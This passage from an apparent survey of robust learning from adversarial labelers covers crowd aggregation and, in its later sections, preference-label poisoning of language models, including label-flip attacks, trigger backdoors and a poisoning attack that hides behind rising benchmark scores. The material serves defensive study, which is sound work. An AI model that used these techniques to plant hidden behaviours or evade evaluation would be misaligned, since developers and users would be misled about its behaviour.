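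A collector who combines groups with quotas could use a similar calculation. Suppose each person may give ten labels, and changing any model's vote takes more than 20 false labels. An attacker would need at least three accounts in each of 11 groups, or 33 in total, to overturn the vote of 35 to 14 to 1.

Voting can also make an attack less successful when the attacker poisons more data than the certificate covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to make the trained language model bring up a chosen subject. With a small model and "Trump" as the subject, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against one model trained on all the data, and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20 models trained on separate parts of it. If the poison was spread evenly, every part contained some, so no certificate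 could have guaranteed this result. The result is for one existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better.

### When adversaries are the majority

Once the adversarial share reaches one half, a learner can't guarantee a single accurate answer, but it may be able to guarantee that a short list of candidates contains at least one. This is called *list-decodable learning*. For the ten labelers who split five against five, the learner would return two classifiers, one for each group.

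Charikar and colleagues explain why the list of answers can stay short. False data that resembles the honest data can't move the answer much, and false data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster with its own answer. A cluster has to be about as large as the honest one to yield a plausible answer, which limits how many such clusters can exist. In the 84% flood, honest labels make up about 16% of the data, so at most six groups of that size fit.

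"Learning from Untrusted Data" proves guarantees for problems with convex losses, such as estimating averages, but not for neural networks. When honest data is in the minority, its bound on the error of an estimated average is proportional to σ/√α, where α is the honest share and σ is the largest standard deviation of the honest data in any direction. For ratings with a standard deviation of one star and an honest share of 16%, this is about 2.5 stars, which is almost useless for an average on a five-star scale. The bound is more useful for estimating thousands of quantities at once, because it barely grows with their number.

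To choose from the list, a developer needs some trusted data. Charikar and colleagues call this the *semi-verified* model, in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a small set of carefully checked examples. The number of checked examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. About 270 checked examples are enough to estimate the accuracy of six classifiers to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence for all six together. For 1,000 classifiers, about 530 are enough. Either number might be too small to train a good classifier from scratch.

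Trusted data can also guide training directly. Konstantinov and colleagues describe an earlier method by Konstantinov and Lampert that uses a trusted subset to decide how much to weight each source. When the candidates are opposites, a single fact can be enough to choose between them. Ilagan, for example, assumed that the larger group of utterances was the safe one.

A small trusted set may contain too few rare items to show how well a learner handles them. If phishing makes up 1% of messages, 270 trusted messages contain about three phishing attempts, which isn't enough to reliably tell a filter that catches most phishing from one that misses most of it. Adding known phishing messages to the set would help.

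## Detecting adversarial labelers when several people label the same item

A collector who buys several labels per item can check labelers against one another without any trusted labels. This redundancy also makes data flooding much less effective. If each account may label an item only once, an adversary with 49,000 labels has one vote on each of 49,000 items and decides the outcome only for items that few other people labeled. Several adversaries labeling the same item are harder to counter, because they can outvote the honest labelers and make one another look reliable.

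### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote counts every labeler equally. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates each labeler's transition matrix, or *confusion matrix*, and weights their votes accordingly. For a yes-or-no question, the matrix is determined by two probabilities, α that the labeler answers "yes" when the truth is "yes", and β that they answer "no" when the truth is "no". The model assumes that labelers make mistakes independently, given the true answer.

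The collector knows neither the true answers nor the matrices, so the usual algorithm, expectation–maximization (EM), alternates between estimating the two. It typically starts from the majority answers and compares each labeler's answers with them to estimate α and β. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, estimates α and β again, and repeats these steps until the estimates converge.

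The *one-coin* model is the special case in which a labeler has the same accuracy p on every item. The best weight for that labeler's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for 90% accuracy, 0.4 for 60%, and zero for guessing. Suppose two 60% labelers call a message spam and one 90% labeler calls it harmless. If both kinds of message are equally common, the message is harmless with probability 80%. A labeler who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.2, so the model reverses their answers, which are then as informative as the 90% labeler's. An adversary therefore gains little by always lying if the model has a good estimate of their accuracy.

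The one-coin model gives the wrong weight to people who always give the same answer. If 80% of messages are spam, a labeler who marks everything as spam is right 80% of the time and gets a weight of 1.4, although their answers contain no information. The full model estimates α = 1 and β = 0 for this labeler and gives their answers no weight.

### Accuracy from agreement rates

In the one-coin model, three labelers are enough to show how reliability can be worked out without any correct answers. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

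p_j p_k + (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k).

Let s = 2p − 1 be a labeler's skill, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If c_jk is twice the agreement rate minus one, the formula simplifies to c_jk = s_j s_k. Three labelers make three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknowns, and

s_1 = √(c_12 c_13 / c_23).

Suppose labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so s_1 = 0.8 and labeler 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for labeler 2 and 70% for labeler 3.

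Three labelers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the collector has to assume that labelers do better than guessing on the whole. The calculation also needs many shared items. If labelers 2 and 3 share only 100 items and happen to agree on 57 instead of the expected 62, labeler 1's estimated accuracy is 102%.

Labelers who collude do more damage than labelers who make mistakes independently. Suppose labelers 2 and 3 always give the same answer as each other and are right 60% of the time, while labeler 1 is honest and right 90% of the time. A majority vote among the three always matches labelers 2 and 3, so it is right only 60% of the time.

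| | 1 and 2 agree | 1 and 3 agree | 2 and 3 agree | True accuracies | Calculated accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labelers | 74% | 66% | 62% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| Labelers 2 and 3 collude | 58% | 58% | 100% | 90%, 60%, 60% | 58%, 100%, 100% |

The formula estimates that the colluders are perfectly accurate and that the honest labeler is barely better than a coin toss. In a larger group, a vote weighted by these estimates would be worse than an unweighted one because the colluders would get nearly all the weight.

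### When almost half the labelers may collude

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, repair the calculation by adding the term that it leaves out. If ε = 1 − p is a labeler's overall error rate, two labelers agree with probability

1 − ε_j − ε_k + 2ε_j ε_k + 2 Cov(ε_j(x), ε_k(x)),

where ε_j(x) is labeler j's chance of being wrong on item x. The covariance is positive when two people tend to be wrong on the same items. For the two colluders it is 0.24, which raises their agreement rate from 52% to 100%. But a labeler whose error rate is the same on every item has zero covariance with everybody, colluders included.

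The method therefore looks for a large group of labelers whose labels have no covariance with anyone else's. It assumes that at least n/2 + 2 of the n labelers follow the one-coin model and are right more than half the time. The rest can do anything, including collude perfectly, and the collector doesn't need to know who they are. This allows up to 8 adversaries among 20 labelers, or 48 among 100.

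Kleindessner and Awasthi show that if only half of the n labelers are honest, the agreement rates could fit either half being the honest one equally well. If n/2 + 2 are honest, any two groups that could be the honest one share at least four members. The three-labeler formula gives the accuracies of those four whichever group is honest, and everyone else's accuracy follows from how often they agree with one of the four.

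The algorithm picks three labelers at random, assumes they are honest, uses them to estimate everyone's accuracy, and checks whether a majority of the crowd then looks independent. It repeats this with other groups of three and keeps the group that fits best. A random group is all honest at least one time in eight, so 35 random groups include an all-honest one with at least 99% probability.

To tolerate nearly half the labelers being adversarial, the method needs every pair of labelers to label many of the same items. This is realistic when a small group labels everything, but not in a public crowd. The bound on the error in the estimated accuracies shrinks with only the eighth root of the number of shared items, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many. Kleindessner and Awasthi report that their method clearly beat existing ones in experiments with adversaries, so its estimates may be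 much more accurate than the bound guarantees.

The assumption that honest people are equally accurate on every item is also doubtful. Two honest labelers who struggle with the same blurry photographs have a positive covariance, and so look a little like colluders. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, allows for this by giving each item a difficulty. In its two-parameter version, the probability that labeler j gets item i right is

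1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_j − b_i))),

where θ_j is the labeler's ability, b_i is the item's difficulty, and a_i measures how sharply the item separates able labelers from the rest. With a_i = 1, someone of ability 1 is right 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, but only 27% of the time on one of difficulty 2.

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted such models to six crowdsourced datasets without using the correct answers. On most of the datasets, the estimated abilities and difficulties correlated highly with those from models given the answers. The inferred labels were more consistently good across datasets than those from most rival methods, though not always the best. If several labelers collude to give an item the same false label, the model may attribute their errors to the item's difficulty rather than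 to them. The procedure also starts from the majority vote, so a dishonest majority could bias it from the start.

### Crowds in which few labelers overlap

In a large crowd most pairs of labelers share no items, so the collector can't calculate most of the agreement rates. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, arrange the values c_jk in a table with a row and a column for each labeler, then fill in the missing entries. In the one-coin model every entry is the product s_j s_k, so the table is a rank-one matrix, meaning that a single list of skills determines all of it. An adversary can put arbitrary numbers in their own row and column.

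The algorithm makes one estimate of a labeler's skill for each person they share items with, by dividing c_jk by that person's current estimated skill. It discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for every labeler until the skills stop changing. Suppose labeler 1 shares items with five people, and the resulting estimates are 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.16, where the last comes from an adversary. With F = 1, the algorithm drops 0.16 and 0.81 and averages the other three to get 0.79.

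Whether this works depends on which labelers share items. Suppose no labeler shares items with more than F adversaries. Ma and Olshevsky prove that the algorithm then recovers the honest labelers' skills if and only if, for any two separate groups of labelers, at least one group has a member who shares items with 2F + 1 or more labelers outside that group. If the collector chooses at random which labelers share items, the share of adversaries this condition allows is about 1/(2 ln ln n) for n labelers. That share falls toward zero very slowly as n grows. It is about 26% for 1,000 labelers, though the formula is only a rough guide for crowds that small, and about 16% for 10 billion.

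Ma and Olshevsky's method did better in experiments than their theorem guarantees. When they added adversaries to 17 public datasets, it had the lowest error on 16 of them. The exception was a dataset whose ordinary labelers were unreliable. On five large datasets, it was the only method that still worked when about half the labelers were adversarial. On some datasets, other methods did better when there were no adversaries, so the protection can reduce accuracy.

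In their simulations, the most harmful adversaries coordinated closely, answered correctly some of the time but less than half, and shared items with many other labelers. A flooder who labels everything meets the last condition by overlapping with the entire crowd, and so counts toward the limit of F adversaries that the method allows for each honest labeler.

### One trusted labeler

Both these methods build on the one-coin model. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses full confusion matrices instead. With K classes, K² numbers describe each honest labeler, and the agreement rate of two honest labelers is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The honest labelers' columns in the agreement table therefore lie in a common subspace of at most K² dimensions, while the adversaries' columns generally lie outside it. The algorithm uses this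 difference to sort the labelers into two groups.

The agreement table doesn't show which group is honest, so the collector can either assume it is the larger one or name one trusted labeler and take that person's group. With a trusted labeler, the method works even if most labelers are adversaries, as long as more than K² labelers are honest, where K is the number of possible labels. That means at least 5 honest labelers for a yes-or-no question and 101 for handwritten digits. The algorithm then merges the suspected adversaries' answers into one vote and adds it to the honest labelers' votes, so 50 adversaries count as one labeler.

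In a simulation, 60 labelers each answered about a fifth of 5,000 three-class questions. The adversaries among them agreed on a wrong answer for half the questions and answered the rest correctly. As the number of adversaries grew, the accuracy of the ordinary Dawid–Skene method fell quickly to about 50%, while the version with one trusted labeler beat every other method for most proportions of adversaries. Results on six real datasets with simulated adversaries were similar.

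The method did worse against adversaries who imitated honest mistakes on the items they weren't attacking. When these adversaries lied about only a few items, it put all the labelers in one group and detected none of the adversaries. Traganitis and Giannakis don't prove how many adversaries the method can withstand, so the limit of K² honest labelers is what the algebra allows in principle.

### Reputation scores

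A simpler approach is to penalize labelers for taking part in disagreements. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) propose two such penalties in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. The *soft* penalty divides one point equally among the labelers who said "yes" to a disputed item and another point equally among those who said "no". If four people say "yes" and one says "no", each of the four gets a quarter of a point and the one who said "no" gets a full point. A labeler's score is their average penalty.

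Colluders can beat the soft penalty by outnumbering honest labelers on the items they attack. Suppose three colluders lie about the same 100 items, and a different pair of honest people labels each item correctly. The colluders' average penalty is a third of a point and the honest labelers' is half a point, so the colluders look better.

The *hard* penalty assigns each whole point to one person, spreading the points as evenly as possible, and then adds up each person's points. In this example, three colluders receive 100 points, or about 33 each, and 200 honest labelers receive the other 100, at most one each. Jagabathula and colleagues recommend the hard penalty when adversaries label many items and the soft penalty when they label few, so the hard penalty is the natural choice against a flood. It could also penalize an honest labeler who has handled a great many disputed items with few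 others on the same side.

The scores assume that most labelers are honest. Even a crude adversary who answers "yes" to everything can be hard to identify if most of the correct answers are "yes". If 80% of the correct answers are "yes" and each person labels five items, about a third of perfectly accurate labelers would also answer "yes" every time. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that the soft penalty works against this kind of adversary under random assignment if the honest majority is large enough. They also prove that the number of labels per person needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of labelers.

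No score can catch every adversary. Suppose k adversaries label the same items as k honest labelers, agree with them wherever other honest people have also labeled the item, and contradict them everywhere else. The collector then cannot tell the two groups apart and can only guess which to believe. The damage depends on how much of the dataset relies on a few honest labelers. If ten prolific volunteers are the only honest labelers for half the items, ten adversaries can force the collector to guess the labels for that half. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that a method based on the hard penalty comes within a constant factor of the best possible result, assuming that each honest labeler either is always right or guesses at random.

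On five real datasets, removing up to ten labelers with bad scores raised the accuracy of six standard aggregation methods by an average of 9.8%. Nobody had added adversaries to this data, so many of the labelers removed were probably careless rather than malicious.

### Aggregation methods under a growing attack

In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) simulated 40 normal labelers, 5 experts and between 0 and 40 adversaries answering yes-or-no questions. Normal labelers were right 60% of the time on average, experts 85% and adversaries 15%. Everyone's accuracy was closer to chance on harder questions. They compared plain voting, voting weighted by each person's past agreement with the consensus, and three probabilistic methods that kept adding labelers until confidence in an answer was high enough.

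Two of the probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, or roughly 24 people. The weighted vote did worst. Its accuracy dropped rapidly and fell below the plain vote's once adversaries reached around 30% of the pool.

This is probably because the weights came from the consensus itself. Once adversaries make up roughly a quarter of this pool, the average labeler is wrong more than half the time, so the consensus is often wrong and the labelers who agree with its errors gain weight. These weights also couldn't go below zero, so the method couldn't reverse an adversary's answers. The probabilistic methods could, but they could also buy a known expert's answer at five times the normal price when a label was uncertain, so part of their advantage may come from the experts. The probabilistic methods' results also varied much more from run to run as the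 number of adversaries rose.

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison of eight methods in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*. They added malicious labelers to two real datasets, up to 60% of the crowd. In one dataset, which has three labels per item, labelers judged whether two product listings describe the same product. In the other, which has 20 labels per item, they judged whether tweets about companies are positive.

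When the malicious labelers always lied, plain voting lost accuracy steadily as their share grew. Methods that estimate reliability stayed more accurate at first, but their accuracy fell to about zero once 40–50% of the labelers were malicious. An accuracy of zero on yes-or-no questions means that the method treats the liars as reliable and reverses the honest answers. Dawid–Skene and a neural network called LAA-S were among the most robust methods here.

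The ranking changed when malicious labelers lied about only a tenth or a fifth of the items and answered the others correctly. Dawid–Skene kept high overall accuracy but did especially badly on the targeted items, because the attackers' correct answers elsewhere raised their estimated reliability. LAA-S and the soft penalty were the most robust. An attacker who knew the method and could see everyone's labels defeated all eight methods with far fewer malicious labelers.

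The product data, with three labels per item, was easier to attack than the tweets. Raising the number of labels per person from 100 to 400 made no significant difference in simulations, perhaps because 100 labels are already enough to judge someone who lies constantly.

### Labelers who earn trust and spend it

Reliability weights give attackers a reason to be mostly honest. If an attacker answers 95% of items correctly and lies about the other 5%, a one-coin model gives them a weight of 2.9 on every item, including the ones they lie about. If two such attackers disagree with three honest labelers who are each right 80% of the time, the attackers' combined weight is 5.9 and the honest labelers' is 4.2, so the model chooses the attackers' label.

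*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) treats an attack on Dawid–Skene as an optimization problem. The attacker maximizes the number of answers changed plus a multiple of the malicious labelers' estimated reliability. To do this, the malicious labelers agree with the honest ones on items where a lie would probably fail, and lie where the vote is close. This is a worst case, because the attacker knows the aggregation method and sees all the honest labels. But partial honesty can help the attacker even without that knowledge. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that as attackers told the truth more often, the accuracy of the more robust methods first fell and then recovered, so the most damaging attacker against those methods lies often but not always.

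*Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the aggregation method. The attacker plans against a familiar method such as Dawid–Skene, hoping the plan also works on the real one. The attacker can also choose which items to label. The paper tests the attack against eight aggregation methods, with five attackers who each label half the items. The last column of the table gives the average share of correct answers that became wrong when the attacker planned against a probabilistic method. The label shares follow from the dataset sizes.

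| Task | Honest labels per item | Attackers' labeler share | Attackers' label share | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 10 | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 3% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment about companies | 20 | 6% | 11% | 11% |
| Whether two products are the same | 3 | 3% | 45% | 55% |

The attackers' share of labelers understates the scale of the attack, which was partly a flood. On the product task, an honest labeler gave 142 labels on average, while each attacker gave about 4,160. With three honest labels per item, five attackers who labeled the same item could win even a plain majority vote, without earning any trust. A quota of 1,000 labels per person would have reduced the attackers' share of labels from 45% to roughly 17%, if few honest labelers exceeded it. Assigning items at random would also have stopped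 the attackers from picking the items on which honest labelers disagreed.

Similar attacks work when labelers give numbers. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) used a dataset in which 38 people rated the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100. The aggregation method gave more weight to people whose ratings were usually close to the combined result. When attackers made up 10% of the labelers, they moved the results for 60 chosen texts by about 10 points, a noticeable but modest shift on a 200-point scale. When they made up 20%, the method gave them higher weights than the honest labelers.

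Fang and colleagues also tested two defenses. One sorts each item's ratings from lowest to highest, splits them into a few groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of these averages. If attackers all push a rating upward, their ratings mostly fall in the top group, where they have little effect on the median. But when there are too many attackers for one group, some of their ratings fall in the next. On temperature forecasts with 30% malicious sources, the result was still off by nearly four degrees.

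The other defense removes the labelers whose absence would change the results most. It reduced the damage further, but the collector must know how many attackers there are. If the collector overestimates the number, the method removes honest labelers too.

### Test questions

*Test questions*, which have known answers, provide evidence about a labeler that colluders can't distort by agreeing with one another. But obtaining correct answers costs money, and a test taken only on joining is weak evidence of how the labeler will behave later. Burke and Klein prefer to keep updating each person's record, but they base that record on the consensus, so it has the same weakness that made their weighted vote fail.

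Attackers who earn trust can pass these tests without knowing which questions are test questions. Chen and colleagues gave every labeler ten randomly chosen test questions. This experiment had two attackers, who labeled no more items than an average honest labeler. The attackers were more accurate than the honest labelers in two of the four datasets. On the product task, they were right 90.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for honest labelers. If everyone had exactly their group's average accuracy, a pass mark of seven out of ten would reject 15% of the honest labelers on that task and only 1% of the attackers.

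Test questions can also leak. They are expensive, so collectors reuse them, and labelers who compare notes can notice which items repeat. Suppose each of 1,000 labelers gets 50 items from a pool of 10,000, plus ten test questions from a pool of 50. If ten labelers compare their lists, about 31 test questions will appear on at least two of them, but only about 11 ordinary items will. The group can then answer the repeated items carefully and label everything else however it likes.

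A pool of 1,000 test questions would largely solve this problem, since only about four of them would appear on two or more of the ten lists, which is fewer than the number of ordinary items that would. A collector who can't afford 1,000 expert answers could instead use ordinary items that many labelers agreed on as test questions. But those items tend to be easy, and an attacker who lies only where honest labelers disagree will label them correctly.

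## Preference labels and user feedback for language models

Developers of language models depend on *preference labels*, which they collect by showing someone a prompt and two answers and asking which answer is better. They also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Adversaries are harder to spot here than in digit or spam labeling, because honest people regularly disagree about which answer is better.

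### How votes become scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, in which people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training looks for the scores that best explain the labels. The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labels directly. It uses the same formula, but an answer's score now depends on how much likelier the model has become to give that answer. False labels enter both methods through the same formula.

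Suppose honest labelers prefer A to B 80% of the time. The score gap is then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If an attacker flips 20% of the labels at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the comparisons, and the estimated gap falls to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

A still has the higher score, and will as long as random flips affect fewer than half of the labels. The smaller gap may not matter much. In theory, training multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by exp(gap/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If τ = 0.1 and the model gave both answers equally often before training, it would then give A about 1,900 times as often as B, compared with about a million times as often without the flips.

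Always voting for B does more damage than flipping at random. When adversaries who do this supply 20% of the labels, A's win rate falls to 64%, and B takes the lead once they supply more than 37.5%. If honest labelers prefer A only 55% of the time, just over 9% is enough to put B ahead.

A win rate of 68% could also come from an honest crowd split 68 to 32. If a fifth of the labelers reversed all their answers, a record of who labeled what could reveal it, because the same people would repeatedly disagree with the rest. But the usual training set for RLHF or DPO contains only the prompt, the two answers and the label, so training pools all labelers' answers by default.

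### Flipping a few well-chosen labels

Experiments on flipped preferences usually set the number or fraction of flipped labels, which corresponds to the label share. They don't assign the flipped labels to particular labelers, so a 5% share could come from one prolific labeler or from 5% of the labelers.

People often quote figures of 0.3% to 0.5% for the amount of poison that can corrupt a model's preferences. A primary source for the 0.5% figure is *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026). They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, so 0.5% is roughly 510 labels. To choose which labels to flip, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and picked out 32 features related to safety. They then flipped the comparisons in which the preferred answer looked safest relative to the rejected one. The table gives scores on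 a standard test of reward models for the smaller of their two models (1 billion parameters).

| How they chose the flipped labels | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| By the gap in reward-model scores | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |

Without flips, the model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat. So the 0.5% figure measures the loss of one ability, while general quality stayed the same. It also applies only to the reward model, since Shi and colleagues didn't train a language model with it. Flipping 0.5% of labels at random did no harm, so nearly all of the attack's harm comes from the choice of labels. Assigning comparisons at random should weaken the attack, as with the FLIP backdoor.

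Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, poisoned example conversations rather than preference labels. They paired prompts written in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies and added these pairs to a set of 15,000 conversations, at rates starting from 0.33%, or about 50 examples. The poisoned models gave more toxic replies to prompts in that dialect, while their replies to standard English changed comparatively little. This attack also planted a behavior rather than lowering overall quality.

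In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied how few labels an attacker needs to flip. They started with an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, and looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect.

Such a set can exist because many different sets of labels produce the same reward model. Suppose the reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of n features. For each comparison, take the difference between the two answers' features, and add it to a running total or subtract it, depending on the label. The labels affect the trained weights only through this total, so any two sets of flips that change it equally have the same effect. The attacker can adjust one label per comparison but has only n conditions to meet. When a dataset has many more comparisons than features,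 the attacker has many sets of flips to choose from, and a standard optimization method can find one that flips few labels.

Kusaka and colleagues then trained three language models with DPO on two public datasets.

| Dataset and model | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, cheaper attack | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13% |
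| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 29% | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 25% | 37% | 8% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 108% | 87% | 30% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 163% | 127% | 20% |

HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons, over twice as many as PKU-SafeRLHF, and it allowed a larger reduction in label flips, as the theory predicts. But the attack with fewer flips also had a weaker effect there. With Phi-3.5-mini, using 30% fewer flips halved the added length. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, there was no reduction in flips. These results again measure a planted behavior, longer answers, and assume an attacker who can see the whole dataset and flip any label in it.

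### Computing the effect of a flip in advance

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) found that for a simple form of DPO, an attacker can calculate the effect of each label flip before training. In this form, the model is *log-linear*, meaning its preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features.

During training, each label pulls on the weights, and the pull is stronger when the model gives the label a lower probability. A label with a probability of 0.9 pulls with a strength of 0.1. If an attacker flips it, the new label has a probability of 0.1 and pulls with a strength of 0.9 in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1. With an original probability of 0.6, the strengths would be 0.4 and 0.6, and the total would still be 1. Flipping a given label therefore changes the overall pull by the same vector, whatever the model has learned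 so far. To steer the model to a chosen target, the attacker has to find a set of labels to flip whose vectors add up to the right total.

An attacker who wants to hit a target model exactly needs to flip at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels, where g is the gradient of the training loss on the honest labels, evaluated at the target, and β is a DPO parameter. The flips have to cancel g, and each can change the gradient by at most 2β. A target close to what honest training would produce usually has a small g, so it tends to take fewer flips to reach.

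In a test on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, Yang and colleagues took 50 comparisons, picked seven at random, and used the combined effect of flipping those seven as the target. Two search algorithms found exactly those seven labels. The model trained on the flipped data was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. This ratio measures closeness to the target, not the quality of the model's answers. The seven flips were 14% of the labels, but the researchers had built the target so that seven flips would reach it. An attacker who chose their own target might need many more flips, or find that no set of flips works.

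A defender can calculate the same vectors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) scores each comparison's impact as β times the distance between the two answers' features. Flipping a label doesn't change this score, so an attacker who controls only labels can't hide a high-impact comparison. The defender guesses K, the largest number of flips an attacker could make, and removes the K comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

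The method does not try to identify false labels or the people who gave them. In tests on three preference datasets, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact comparisons, while the softer version gave a more gradual trade-off between robustness and keeping honest data. Removal loses useful data because it discards the comparisons whose answers differ most, and most of them may well be honest.

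The theory doesn't settle whether removal is worth this cost. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores, s the next highest score, and N the number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues bound the error in the training pull by

(Ks + S)/N + Ks/(N − K).

With no defense, K flips can change the pull by at most S/N, which is never larger. Removal can therefore improve the worst case only if the discarded comparisons are so similar to the rest that losing them hardly matters. Yang and colleagues note that their guarantee can't be used to rank methods. It also offers no protection against a flood, because if K is at least half of the dataset, every label left after the removal could be false.

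### Learning scores and reliability together

A developer who records who gave each label can estimate the labelers' reliability along with the scores. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do this by adding one number per labeler to the Bradley–Terry formula. Labeler s prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β_s(r_A − r_B))).

This β_s, which is unrelated to the β in DPO, ranges from −1 to 1. With a score gap of 1.39, a labeler with β_s = 1 picks A 80% of the time, one with β_s = 0 guesses, and one with β_s = −1 picks A 20% of the time. If a fifth of the labelers reverse all their answers, A wins 68% of the comparisons, as in the earlier example. But an algorithm that correctly assigns those labelers a β_s of −1 reverses their votes and recovers the full gap.

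Their algorithm, BoRaEM, alternates between estimating the scores and estimating β_s for each labeler. An older method, HBTL, uses the same formula but fits it differently. CrowdBT, from 2013, assumes each labeler follows the ordinary formula some of the time and the reversed formula the rest of the time.

Like agreement rates, the labels are equally consistent with a mostly honest crowd and with one that mostly reports the opposite of the truth, so using any of the three methods requires some reason to believe that most labelers are honest.

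Shejole and colleagues tested these methods on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. They added simulated spammers who answered at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or reversed their answers, and they also tested an equal mixture of the three. Spammers made up as much as 44.4% of all workers. Each spammer gave about as many labels as an average worker, so the spammers' share of labels rose with their share of workers, and the results don't cover data flooding.

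As the number of spammers increased, the plain Bradley–Terry model and two other methods that ignore worker reliability lost a lot of accuracy. BoRaEM, HBTL and HBTL's close relative HTCV held up best, followed by CrowdBT. Without added spammers, using the record of who labeled what barely improved accuracy. The plain model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly and BoRaEM 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions, so there was probably little unreliability left to correct.

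It's less clear how well this would work for language models. The average face appeared in about 55 comparisons, which is plenty for estimating its score. If each answer appears in only one comparison, the algorithm can't estimate a separate score for every answer and needs a reward model that works from the text. Shejole and colleagues leave combining the algorithm with a reward model for future work.

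Labelers who each give only a few labels are also a problem. In a simulation with 25,000 comparisons in total, all the methods got worse as the number of labelers rose from 500 to 8,000, although BoRaEM declined less than CrowdBT. Labelers are also harder to judge when the answers they compare are close in quality. Even if the scores are known, an honest labeler who picks the better answer 80% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting six or more of ten comparisons wrong. If the answers are closer and the labeler picks the better one only 60% of the time, the chance is 17%.

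### Attackers who also supply the answers

Some attackers can add whole comparisons and write the answers themselves. They typically try to plant a behavior, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect them. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter reward model was 73% accurate on clean comparisons, and poisoned models kept their accuracy even when 10% of the training data was poisoned. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes an attack that makes a model mention a chosen subject favorably or unfavorably, also without reducing accuracy on clean preferences.

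*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) ran the broadest test, with 22 language models in eight scenarios. One type of attack made the model mention particular content, such as a brand or a politician. The other made it less helpful or otherwise worse behaved when a trigger was present. The study found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned labels and the attack's effect. Larger models were not always more resistant, and some attacks also worked with triggers that the poisoned data didn't contain.

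A poisoned model can look like an improvement. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained with DPO on comparisons from HH-RLHF, 10% of which were poisoned. Both models became more likely to express a negative view of AI when the subject came up, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. Their scores on the ordinary benchmark still rose, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen a reason to release them.

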